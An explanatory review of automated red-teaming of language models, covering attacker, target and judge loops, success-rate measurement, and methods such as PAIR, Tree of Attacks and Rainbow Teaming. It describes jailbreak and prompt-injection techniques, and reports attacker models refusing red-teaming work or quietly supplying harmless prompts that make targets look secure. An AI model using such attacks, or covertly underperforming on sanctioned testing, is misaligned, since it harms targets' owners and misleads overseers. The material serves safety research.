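# Safety-trained assistants as attackers in automated red-teaming

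## What automated red-teaming is and who plays the attacker

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. For a language model, this means writing inputs that might draw out something the developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or a stranger's phone number. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recruited 324 crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks; about 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them. Hand-written tests are slow and expensive, and they mainly cover what the most active testers think of. Automated red-teaming gives the writing to a second language model, which can produce hundreds of thousands of attempts. The choice of that second model matters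 because the most capable candidates have been trained not to write such inputs.

### The loop

A run starts with a goal, a short statement of a result that the model under test should not produce. The attacker model writes an input meant to produce that result, and the model under test, called the target, replies. A judge then decides whether the reply meets the goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) treats the attacker, target and judge as the three foundational parts of the method. Many systems also give the attacker feedback so that its next attempt can build on the last.

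Suppose a developer gives a chatbot the number 4817 and tells it never to disclose the number. An attacker model tries to get the chatbot, the target, to reveal it. In the first round the attacker asks for the number directly, and the target declines. The judge, which can be a few lines of code that search the reply for "4817", finds nothing and reports a failure. The attacker then receives its failed attempt and the target's reply, and tries something less direct, perhaps a request for a short story in which a character opens a safe with the number. If the story contains 4817, the judge reports a success and the run ends. Otherwise the attacker keeps trying, up to a limit of, say, twenty attempts.

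Even this judge can be wrong. The code will miss the secret number if the target spells it out in words. A language model that does not know the secret could replace the code, but it may credit the attacker when the target has merely invented a number. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a language model, a small classifier or a fixed rule as the judge, depending on the goal, which comes from a separate goal generator.

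Designs differ most in the feedback they use. *CART* (2026) keeps a memory of past tests, with failures and scores for each category of risk, and uses it to choose where to probe next. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the target diagnoses why an attack failed in the same session as the attack. Only that diagnosis goes to an external attacker, which combines it with the history of earlier attempts to write the next attack.

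### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

This literature covers two families of attack, which writers often confuse. One is the jailbreak, in which the person typing tries to get help that the model's training steers it away from giving. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define it as submitting a modified version of a forbidden request in the hope of an on-topic answer to the original. Their attacker sees only the chat window, has no access to the model's weights, and may adapt each version based on the replies to earlier ones.

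In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the target will read in the course of its work, such as a web page or an email. *GreyZone* (2026) describes these as adversarial instructions in content that an agent encounters. An agent is a model that acts through tools as well as answering. Suppose the chatbot with the secret number also summarises its owner's email. An outsider could send a message telling it to append any stored numbers to the summary. The owner has done nothing wrong, and the attacker never talks to the chatbot. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained in a 2024 post that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

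The loop is nearly the same whether the attacker's text arrives as a user's instruction or inside an outside document. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* uses the same algorithm for both and changes only how the text arrives.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the outcome of a run as an attack success rate: the share of goals for which at least one attempt got the forbidden result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in a form equivalent to

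$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{for some } t\le K:\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of goals, $q_i$ is one goal, $y_{it}$ is the target's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. The name misleads slightly, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the rate counts goals met, and a method that fails 49 times and works once still scores a full success on that goal.

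A success rate therefore means little without $K$, the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a real comparison described by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31 against the same Llama 2 model. The higher score used the best of 392 replies per goal, and the lower used a single reply. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies very random, and got a success rate of 0.83. That rate is partly due to the requests, many of which they thought broke no reasonable policy, but it is still a high baseline for an attack to beat.

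The measured success rate depends just as much on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three models. A judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave a rate of 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) attributes such gaps partly to judges using different definitions of success.

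A judge can also err in different directions on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one target and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

If the judge that grades success also guides the attacker from turn to turn, the attacker may learn to get high scores without succeeding against the target. *AMT-X* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own design.

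### The first large run

The idea of using one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, by putting a hand-written description of a polite assistant before every conversation. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

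They compared four ways of producing test questions.

In zero-shot generation, the researchers gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list. They sampled half a million different questions this way. The judge classified 3.7% of the chatbot's replies (18,444) as offensive.

Few-shot generation put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, chosen at random but weighted towards ones that had drawn offensive replies. The weight rose exponentially with the judge's score, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the earlier ones.

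For supervised learning, Gopher was trained further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded. It then did about as well as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies most often. The attacker wrote questions, the target answered, and training reinforced questions whose answers the judge scored as likely to be offensive. A penalty kept the attacker close to its starting behaviour, since otherwise it would repeat a single successful question. With the weakest penalty tested, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries.

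Perez and colleagues also searched the replies to the half-million questions for runs of 13 consecutive words from the training data, and found 1,709 leaks. A separate batch of 100,000 questions about phone numbers produced 3,206 replies that contained a phone number, and some of the numbers were real. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offence in the replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written test set, so the automated method was finding things that people had missed. The counts of offensive replies all depend on the judge's labels, and the researchers warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased.

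They also argued for letting a model attack itself, because its weaknesses and the questions it generates come from the same training and so should overlap. In one instance, the attacker asked for a particular organisation's email address, which the target had memorised. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* adopts part of this idea, using the target to diagnose failures but not to do the writing.

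Researchers using Gopher as the attacker in 2022 did not have to worry about refusals, because it was a pretrained model built to continue text and had not been trained to refuse. For longer conversations, they began the attacker's prompt by stating outright that the user was trying to provoke the chatbot into toxic remarks, and Gopher still wrote the user's lines. The text it had to write was also fairly mild, with only 2.3% of the zero-shot questions offensive in themselves, compared with 36% of the human-written ones.

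### Once the best models were assistants

The change was already visible in work by Ganguli and colleagues later that year. Their crowdworkers attacked plain language models and models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences between replies into a reward for being helpful and harmless. Plain models were about as easy to attack at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion, while the models trained with feedback got harder to attack as they grew. By 2023 the leading commercial systems were safety-trained assistants, meaning chat models trained both to help and to refuse certain harmful requests. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5.

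Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps protect it as a target but makes it harder to use as an attacker. A strong assistant has the knowledge and fluency to write good attacks, but a request for a prompt that extracts crime instructions looks much like the requests it was trained to refuse. This training can be bypassed (the attacks Wei and colleagues built worked on over 96% of the prompts they tested), but a red-teaming run can need thousands of attacks, and each refusal leaves one fewer to try on the target.

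Srivastava and colleagues recommend using older models with weaker safeguards to attack and the newest ones to judge. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without measurements, and concede that it does not always hold. Some researchers follow it anyway. In 2026, for example, Nguyen and colleagues still used Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, to refine the prompts in their runs of an attack method called PAIR.

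Others ask a current assistant to play the attacker. In a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Kimi K2 Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, served as both attacker and judge against Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 goals. The attacker in *AMT-X* was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ordinary assistant is the easiest attacker to obtain, since anyone with an account can call one, but it is also the most likely to refuse.

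A developer can avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model, a variant trained to follow instructions without the training that produces refusals. Outsiders rarely have access to one, but they can take a safety-trained model with public weights and alter those weights until it stops refusing, or download a model that somebody else has altered this way. This is called a refusal-removed model. It may look much like a helpful-only model from the outside, but the two could differ in how well they work because only the refusal-removed model went through refusal training.

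The remaining option is to train a model specifically to attack, using reinforcement learning, as was done with Gopher in the last of the four methods. OpenAI has described a setup in which an ordinary assistant, GPT-4T, brainstorms goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and a separate model learns by reinforcement to trick ChatGPT into meeting them. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) was also trained for the job, and OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as it used for some of its largest post-training runs.

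The Gopher attacker started from a model with no safety training, so learning to attack could not erode any. Starting from a safety-trained assistant raises two questions. The first is whether it will attack at all, and do it well, since a poor attack makes a vulnerable target look safe. The second is whether, after learning over many thousands of rewarded attempts to get harmful material out of other models, it still behaves like an assistant when asked for help with something else.

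## How prompted attackers work in PAIR, Tree of Attacks and Rainbow Teaming

The simplest way to get an attacker is to give an existing chat model written instructions, without changing its weights. Three methods published between October 2023 and February 2024 do this, and researchers still build on them and compare new methods against them. All three require only the ability to send the target text and read its replies. PAIR runs many short conversations in parallel, Tree of Attacks builds and prunes a tree of attack variants, and Rainbow Teaming fills a grid with different kinds of attacks.

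### PAIR

The automated attack that PAIR set out to beat was GCG, which searches for a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that tips the target into complying. The string is usually gibberish, and the search needs the target's weights. At 500 steps of 512 candidates each, it also takes about 256,000 queries per goal. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had a language model write ordinary, readable prompts instead. PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. A single conversation, or stream, goes like this:

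1. The attacker receives a system prompt that casts it as a red-teaming assistant and gives it the goal, a persuasion strategy, some examples and an output format.
2. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to change, followed by a new prompt.
3. The target receives the prompt alone and replies.
4. A judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
5. A success ends the run. After a failure, the prompt, the reply and the score join the attacker's conversation, and the attacker goes back to step 2 until it runs out of rounds.

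In PAIR, only the attacker keeps the history of its stream. In the example of the chatbot guarding the number 4817, the attacker's history would show that asking outright had failed, while the chatbot would receive the story about the safe with no record of the earlier request. A target that kept the history might refuse more readily, or it might give in after repeated attempts, but PAIR tests neither possibility.

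Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of up to 3 rounds each, for a budget of 90 queries per goal. They divided the streams among three system prompts, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play alone succeeded on 82 goals against Vicuna, compared with 88 for the three together. They chose many short streams over a few long ones because most successes came on the first or second query. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

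Those early successes make it unclear how much the refinement contributes. With 90 tries per goal, even an attacker that learned nothing from its failures could succeed on many goals, so the number of tries probably accounts for a good part of PAIR's success.

The main test used the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten kinds of harm. PAIR succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It rarely succeeded against the models that Chao and colleagues considered the most heavily safety-trained, scoring 4% on Llama 2 and 3% and 0% on two versions of Claude. GCG succeeded on 56% of the goals against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2, the two targets whose weights it could use. PAIR's readable prompts were also harder to filter. A defence that rejects improbable-looking text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56%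 to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

The "twenty queries" in the title of the PAIR paper refers only to goals on which the attack succeeded. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 48 of 100 goals, using 23.7 queries on average. The other 52 goals presumably used all 90 queries each, for a total of about 5,800 queries, or 121 per success. This is still far fewer queries than GCG uses.

The success rates also depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues tested six candidate judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta built from Llama 2, because it made that mistake on only 7% of the failures and anyone can download it. However, it also missed 47% of the real successes. PAIR's true success rates were therefore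 probably somewhat higher than the published ones, although a missed success does not end a run and the attacker may succeed again later.

#### Which model attacks best

The attacker in the main experiments was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Chao and colleagues called it the best open model available at the time. They also tried two other attackers, with Vicuna as the target throughout:

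| Attacker | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 came last, which somewhat surprised them because by their figures it was the largest of the three. They suggest two causes, one of which is that Mixtral and Vicuna lack GPT-3.5's safety alignment, "which is helpful for red-teaming". This is an early statement of the problem with safety-trained attackers, and it is accompanied by a measured gap of 19 points.

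The other cause they suggest is formatting. PAIR needs the attacker's output in a fixed structure so that a program can pick out the new prompt. With an open model, the researchers could write the first characters of the answer and let the model continue. They could not do this with GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, and GPT-3.5 tended to invent an assessment of a previous attempt when there had been none. Starting the answer for the model may also make a refusal less likely, because the model is already partway into the task. In that case the two causes overlap, and the 19 points cannot be divided between them.

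Chance is a smaller but real concern. In a separate test of the attacker's instructions, Mixtral scored 93% against Vicuna, five points more than the same pairing scored in the comparison of attackers. Vicuna's ten-point deficit as an attacker is therefore not very reliable, but GPT-3.5's deficit is harder to dismiss.

In that separate test, removing the examples of adversarial prompts from the attacker's instructions also lowered success from 93% to 76% and made the attacks blunter and less inventive. Removing the written assessment instead lowered success to 87%. The 17-point drop from removing the examples was nearly as large as the drop from replacing Mixtral with GPT-3.5. A comparison that gives all attackers the same instructions may therefore partly measure which model those instructions suit.

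### Tree of Attacks

Each PAIR stream follows a single sequence of attempts, so if the attacker's second idea is bad, the third still builds on it. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker tries several continuations at each point and only the promising ones are kept. A second language model, the evaluator, checks that each prompt is still a request for what the goal describes and scores the target's replies from 1 to 10.

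1. The tree starts as a single point, holding the goal and an empty history.
2. For each live branch, the attacker reads that branch's history and writes several new prompts.
3. The evaluator discards prompts that have drifted off the goal, before the target receives them.
4. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the answers. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the run.
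5. If more branches remain than the tree may hold, only those with the highest scores survive.
6. The process returns to step 2 until it reaches the maximum depth.

Suppose the attacker trying to get the secret number writes four prompts, and one asks for a story about a safe but not for the combination. Step 3 removes that prompt, which would waste a query because the chatbot would simply write the story. This step should also catch many attacker refusals, since an attacker that writes something harmless instead of an attack has usually changed the subject. PAIR has no such check and would send the harmless text to the target.

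The published settings let the attacker write 4 prompts per branch, keep at most 10 branches and go 10 levels deep. Multiplying width by branching by depth gives 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 queries per goal. The real ceiling is a little lower because the tree starts small. It has 4 prompts at the first level and 16 at the second, and only from the third level on can it reach 40, so the most it can send is

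$$4+16+8\times 40=340.$$

The number is usually far below that because the method prunes off-topic prompts and often succeeds early. Mehrotra and colleagues tested both the method and PAIR on 50 harmful requests that Chao and colleagues had selected from the larger AdvBench set. Their query counts seem to include the failed goals, unlike the averages in the PAIR paper.

| Target | Tree of Attacks: success | Tree of Attacks: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
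|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

On most targets, Tree of Attacks succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries. Some of its advantage on the harder goals may come from a higher query limit. PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries there, which implies a limit of 60 queries per goal. Tree of Attacks could use several times as many, as it evidently did on Claude 3 Opus.

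In the Llama 2 row, Tree of Attacks failed on 96% of goals yet averaged only 66.4 queries. Its failed runs therefore averaged at most about 69 queries, out of a possible 340. Most of the tree's prompts never reached the target, presumably because the evaluator discarded many as off-topic.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and pruning separately against GPT-4 Turbo. Without off-topic pruning, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4 and success fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute the lower success to the limit of ten branches kept at each level, since off-topic prompts that score well can push out all the useful ones. Without branching, a version that wrote one prompt at a time succeeded on only 48% of goals, even though the researchers ran it 40 times per goal to make up for its smaller size. This is close to PAIR's 44% against the same target, as expected, because PAIR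 is essentially Tree of Attacks without branching or pruning. The 48% result is also better evidence than PAIR's own results that choosing among attempts helps more than just making many of them.

Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the attacker, and they say they chose it because it was PAIR's default. The first PAIR experiments had used Vicuna, before Mixtral came out. Chao and colleagues describe Vicuna as less safety-aligned than GPT-3.5. The evaluator was GPT-4, a safety-trained assistant whose instructions also cast it as a red-teaming assistant. Using the more safety-trained model to judge attacks rather than write them is close to what Srivastava and colleagues later recommended. In a check of its labels, GPT-4 missed no real successes but wrongly counted 13% of the failures as successes.

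Mehrotra and colleagues made a similar choice when they used the model WizardVicuna30B-Uncensored to generate 123 more harmful requests for a second test set. The results on that set were much the same.

### Rainbow Teaming

PAIR and Tree of Attacks both start from a particular forbidden request and stop at the first prompt that works. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the target will answer that request. It is less useful for finding out what kinds of attack work, or for collecting varied examples to train on. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for those purposes. It adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computing that looks for the best solution of each type instead of the single best one.

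Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of prompts in a grid, with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. One cell might hold the best fraud request found so far that uses misspellings, and the next cell the best one that uses role-play.

1. A language model writes some starting prompts for the archive. An existing dataset can supply them instead.
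2. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive, and a destination cell for its offspring. It favours cells whose current prompt works badly.
3. The attacker, here called the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
4. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to its parent.
5. The target answers the new prompt.
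6. A judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and picks the more unsafe of the two.
7. The winning prompt keeps the cell, and the process returns to step 2.

The judge compares two answers because, as Samvelyan and colleagues argue, language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores out of ten. Scoring would also stall the search once a prompt scored 10, because no later prompt could beat it. The program asks the judge several times, swapping the order of the answers, and takes the majority verdict to reduce the effect of that order.

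Reusing old prompts helps because an attack that works for one crime often works for another with small changes. Writing each prompt from scratch did worse, and so did rewriting prompts only within their own cell. The similarity check in step 4 rejected about 24% of the rewrites. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive filled up with near-copies of a few strong prompts.

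A published run lasted 2,000 iterations. If each iteration produced one candidate, there were 20 per cell, or about 15 after the similarity check. But Samvelyan and colleagues processed candidates in batches of 16 to 64. If each iteration was a whole batch, the run produced between 32,000 and 128,000 candidates. Either way, the method takes far more computation than PAIR, and they say it needs extensive computing resources.

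#### What 92% means here

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4. The rate was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. PAIR succeeded 4% of the time against the same Llama 2 model. Most of this difference comes from how the two papers define success. PAIR has to get an answer to one specified request, while Rainbow Teaming has to find a working prompt for each cell and can choose whichever fraud or threat the target is least likely to refuse.

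Samvelyan and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming on the 100 specific goals of JailbreakBench, allowing four replies to each prompt. It succeeded on 7 goals according to the benchmark's own classifier and on 41 according to Llama Guard, a roughly sixfold difference. PAIR, using the same model as its attacker, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively. Rainbow Teaming still did better than PAIR, but these results are much less impressive than the 92% figure suggests.

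The automatic judge in the cybersecurity tests also overestimated the attacks' success. It marked every prompt in the archive as a success against all four targets, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%.

Samvelyan and colleagues trained the Llama 2 model to refuse prompts from 12 archives and tested it on 3 others. The success rate of prompts from those 3 fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge. When they ran the whole attack again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%, so testing only on the held-out archives would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

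#### The mutator

Samvelyan and colleagues describe both the mutator and the judge as "an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B model", without saying whether the model had been trained to refuse. Elsewhere they write "Llama 2-chat 70B" for the public chat model, which Meta did train to refuse, so the mutator may have been a different version. If the mutator was trained to refuse, Rainbow Teaming is an example of a safety-trained assistant attacking successfully over thousands of rewrites. Otherwise, it provides no evidence about safety-trained attackers.

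Rainbow Teaming's rewriting task may itself make refusals less likely. Its mutator receives an existing prompt and a few worked examples, and has to change the prompt's topic or style, whereas PAIR's attacker has to devise a way of making another model misbehave. A cautious assistant might well agree to edit a prompt but refuse to plan an attack, though Samvelyan and colleagues did not report a test of this alongside their main results.

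In their JailbreakBench table, PAIR succeeded on 4 of 100 goals with Mixtral as the attacker and on 1 with the Rainbow Teaming mutator, according to the same classifier. This is consistent with Mixtral being the better attacker, but the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from.

### Their use as baselines

By 2026 these methods served mostly as templates and points of comparison. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints PAIR and calls it "a general red teaming template". *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents Rainbow Teaming as three replaceable parts: the features that define the grid, the mutator and the judge's preference. *TRAP*, a jailbreaking paper from October 2026, cites both PAIR and Tree of Attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues were still running PAIR that year.

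Papers on new attacks often include reruns of older methods, and the results can differ greatly from the original ones. In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) ran PAIR and Tree of Attacks on the 200 standard goals of another benchmark, HarmBench. Across seven targets, PAIR scored between 24.5% and 52.5%, and Tree of Attacks between 13.5% and 40.5%. PAIR scored higher on every target, the reverse of what Mehrotra and colleagues had found.

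The figures for single targets moved even more.

| Target and method | Original paper | Rerun by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 88% | 28.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, Tree of Attacks | 98% | 22% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B, PAIR | 4% | 29% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B, Tree of Attacks | 4% | 19.5% |

A stricter judge would explain the lower rates on Vicuna, but not why Llama 2 looks seven times as vulnerable to PAIR. The goals were different too, and Zhao and colleagues wrote their own judge, which requires a reply to contain no refusal and to answer the prompt directly. They put its agreement with human checks at 85%. Because these changes were made together, their effects can't be separated. Zhao and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which scored between 81% and 99%, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

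Their query counts include every call to the attacker, the judge and the target, so 90 rounds of PAIR come to 270 queries. Counted this way, PAIR averaged between 147 and 230 queries per goal, and Tree of Attacks between 413 and 586. This is a fair way to measure the resources an attack uses, but the totals are not comparable with the 10 or 20 queries in the original papers, which count only calls to the target.

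### Attackers that hold a conversation

PAIR, Tree of Attacks and Rainbow Teaming all send the target isolated prompts, whereas a person trying to mislead a chatbot would more likely talk to it for a while. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested whether ordinary chat models could do that without extra training. It used Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters), Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attackers and targets. The attackers had 100 harmful questions as goals, with five turns or attempts allowed for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the replies from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

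They compared six tactics, first with each model attacking a copy of itself. The scores below are for the most harmful reply in each run, averaged over the four models.

| Tactic | What happens | Attacker calls per goal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The harmful question goes straight to the target | 0 | 1.07 |
| Insist | A fixed sentence keeps asking for a different answer | 0 | 1.23 |
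| Objective Disclosing Start | The attacker asks the question, then argues | 4 | 1.52 |
| Objective Concealing Start | The attacker opens the conversation however it likes | 5 | 1.74 |
| Adaptive | A simplified PAIR, with a fresh target at each attempt | 5 | 1.84 |
| Multi-Attempt Objective Concealing Start | As in the concealing start, but with five candidate messages per turn, of which the most successful is kept | 25 | 2.07 |

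The simplified PAIR came second, although its attacker saw only the target's replies and never the judge's score. The tactic that beat it made five times as many calls and used the same judge to choose among candidates and to report the result, which favours messages that the judge overrates. Of the two tactics with five attacker calls, the concealing start did slightly better on Mixtral and the larger Llama, and the simplified PAIR did slightly better on the other two models. The older design was therefore still competitive with conversational attacks, at least with five attacker calls. Hiding the goal at the start did help attackers, who often came up with a cover story in the first turn that was good enough to get a harmful answer straight away.

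All the averages are low. A score of 2 means a warning or some general information, and only Mixtral attacking itself with the most resource-intensive tactic averaged above 3. Kour and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models make effective red-teamers. The scores support the claim that these attackers do better than asking the question outright, but they do not show that such attackers would find most of a target's weaknesses.

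Kour and colleagues then had every model attack every other, using the concealing start. Mixtral was the best attacker against all four targets, with an average score of 1.84. The larger Llama scored 1.51, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.49 and the smaller Llama 1.39. Mixtral was also the easiest target and the smaller Llama the hardest. Kour and colleagues attribute Mixtral's weakness as a target to limited alignment during training, and report a strong correlation between how easy a model is to attack and how well it attacks.

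The correlation rests on four models. Kendall's tau, the measure they use, looks at each pair of models and asks whether the better attacker is also the easier target. Four models make six pairs. Five of these agree and one does not, since the larger Llama was a slightly better attacker than GPT-3.5 Turbo but a harder target, so

$$\tau=\frac{5-1}{6}\approx 0.67.$$

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of those would agree with the other ranking at least this well, so this would happen by chance about one time in six.

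Together, the two experiments make a better case for less safety-trained attackers than either does alone. Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 in both, even though Chao and colleagues and Kour and colleagues used different tactics, goals and judges. However, neither team changed a model's safety training while leaving the rest of it alone. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 come from different companies and differ in size, training data and how well they stick to a format, and any of these could make one a better attacker. The attackers also all date from 2023, and a newer assistant may be much better at devising attacks, much more inclined to refuse, or both.

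## Why attacker models refuse, and what a refusal does to the test

Many newer assistants refuse to act as the attacker even when their instructions describe the task as red-teaming. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with a method in which the attacker plans a whole conversation with the target. For 100 harmful goals tried against each of three targets, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for 16, 21 and 17, and most of those attacks were weak. The targets came from three companies and ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters, yet the counts barely changed, so the attacker probably caused the low numbers.

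*ADVERSA* (2026) gives a similar figure for an older model. In its preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The earlier figure is a share of goals, while this one is a share of single requests, and both are side observations from projects that needed a working attacker. Still, they suggest that refusals can take up most of a run.

### What a refusal looks like

An open refusal is the easiest kind to spot. In *ATTCK-R*, the attacker has to return four labelled fields: suggested tactics, a plan, the reasoning behind it and the next prompt. For a goal about a defamatory article accusing a US president of drug addiction, Llama 3.3 returned a paragraph saying that the task was unethical and possibly illegal. The program could not find a prompt there, so the run stopped. This can happen on the first turn or several turns into a conversation.

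An open refusal at least produces an error that someone may investigate. But a model that is bad at following the format causes the same error, so the error alone does not prove a refusal. GPT-3.5's trouble with PAIR's format illustrates how hard it can be to tell the two apart without reading the output.

Llama 3.3 also refused in a way that caused no error. It filled in every field correctly but supplied a harmless prompt. The conversation then continued, sometimes for many turns, without a real jailbreak attempt. In the example of the chatbot guarding the number 4817, such an attacker might ask for general advice on keeping numbers secret. The chatbot would give the advice, the judge would search it for 4817, and the exchange would count as a failed attack. After twenty such rounds, the chatbot would look very secure even though the attacker had never tried to get the number.

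Rahman and colleagues found that a program can deal with open refusals by enforcing the output format. Enforcing the format doesn't prevent harmless prompts, and it might produce more of them, since a model can fill a required field with something innocuous. Extensively rewriting the instructions made harmless prompts less common, but the models still weren't usable across all 100 goals. The researchers used only attackers from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models, because no other models they tried complied consistently.

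#### Refusals in the reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the refusal can start there. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a paper from Microsoft, trained attackers by reinforcement learning and measured the same models before training for comparison. The target was GPT-4.1, and the attackers received instructions describing an attack strategy. Before training, they scored as follows:

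| Untrained attacker | Messages per attack | Success on AdvBench | Success on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | up to 5 | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | up to 5 | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in the table, succeeded on one of HarmBench's 200 goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves, or reason for so long that they lose focus.

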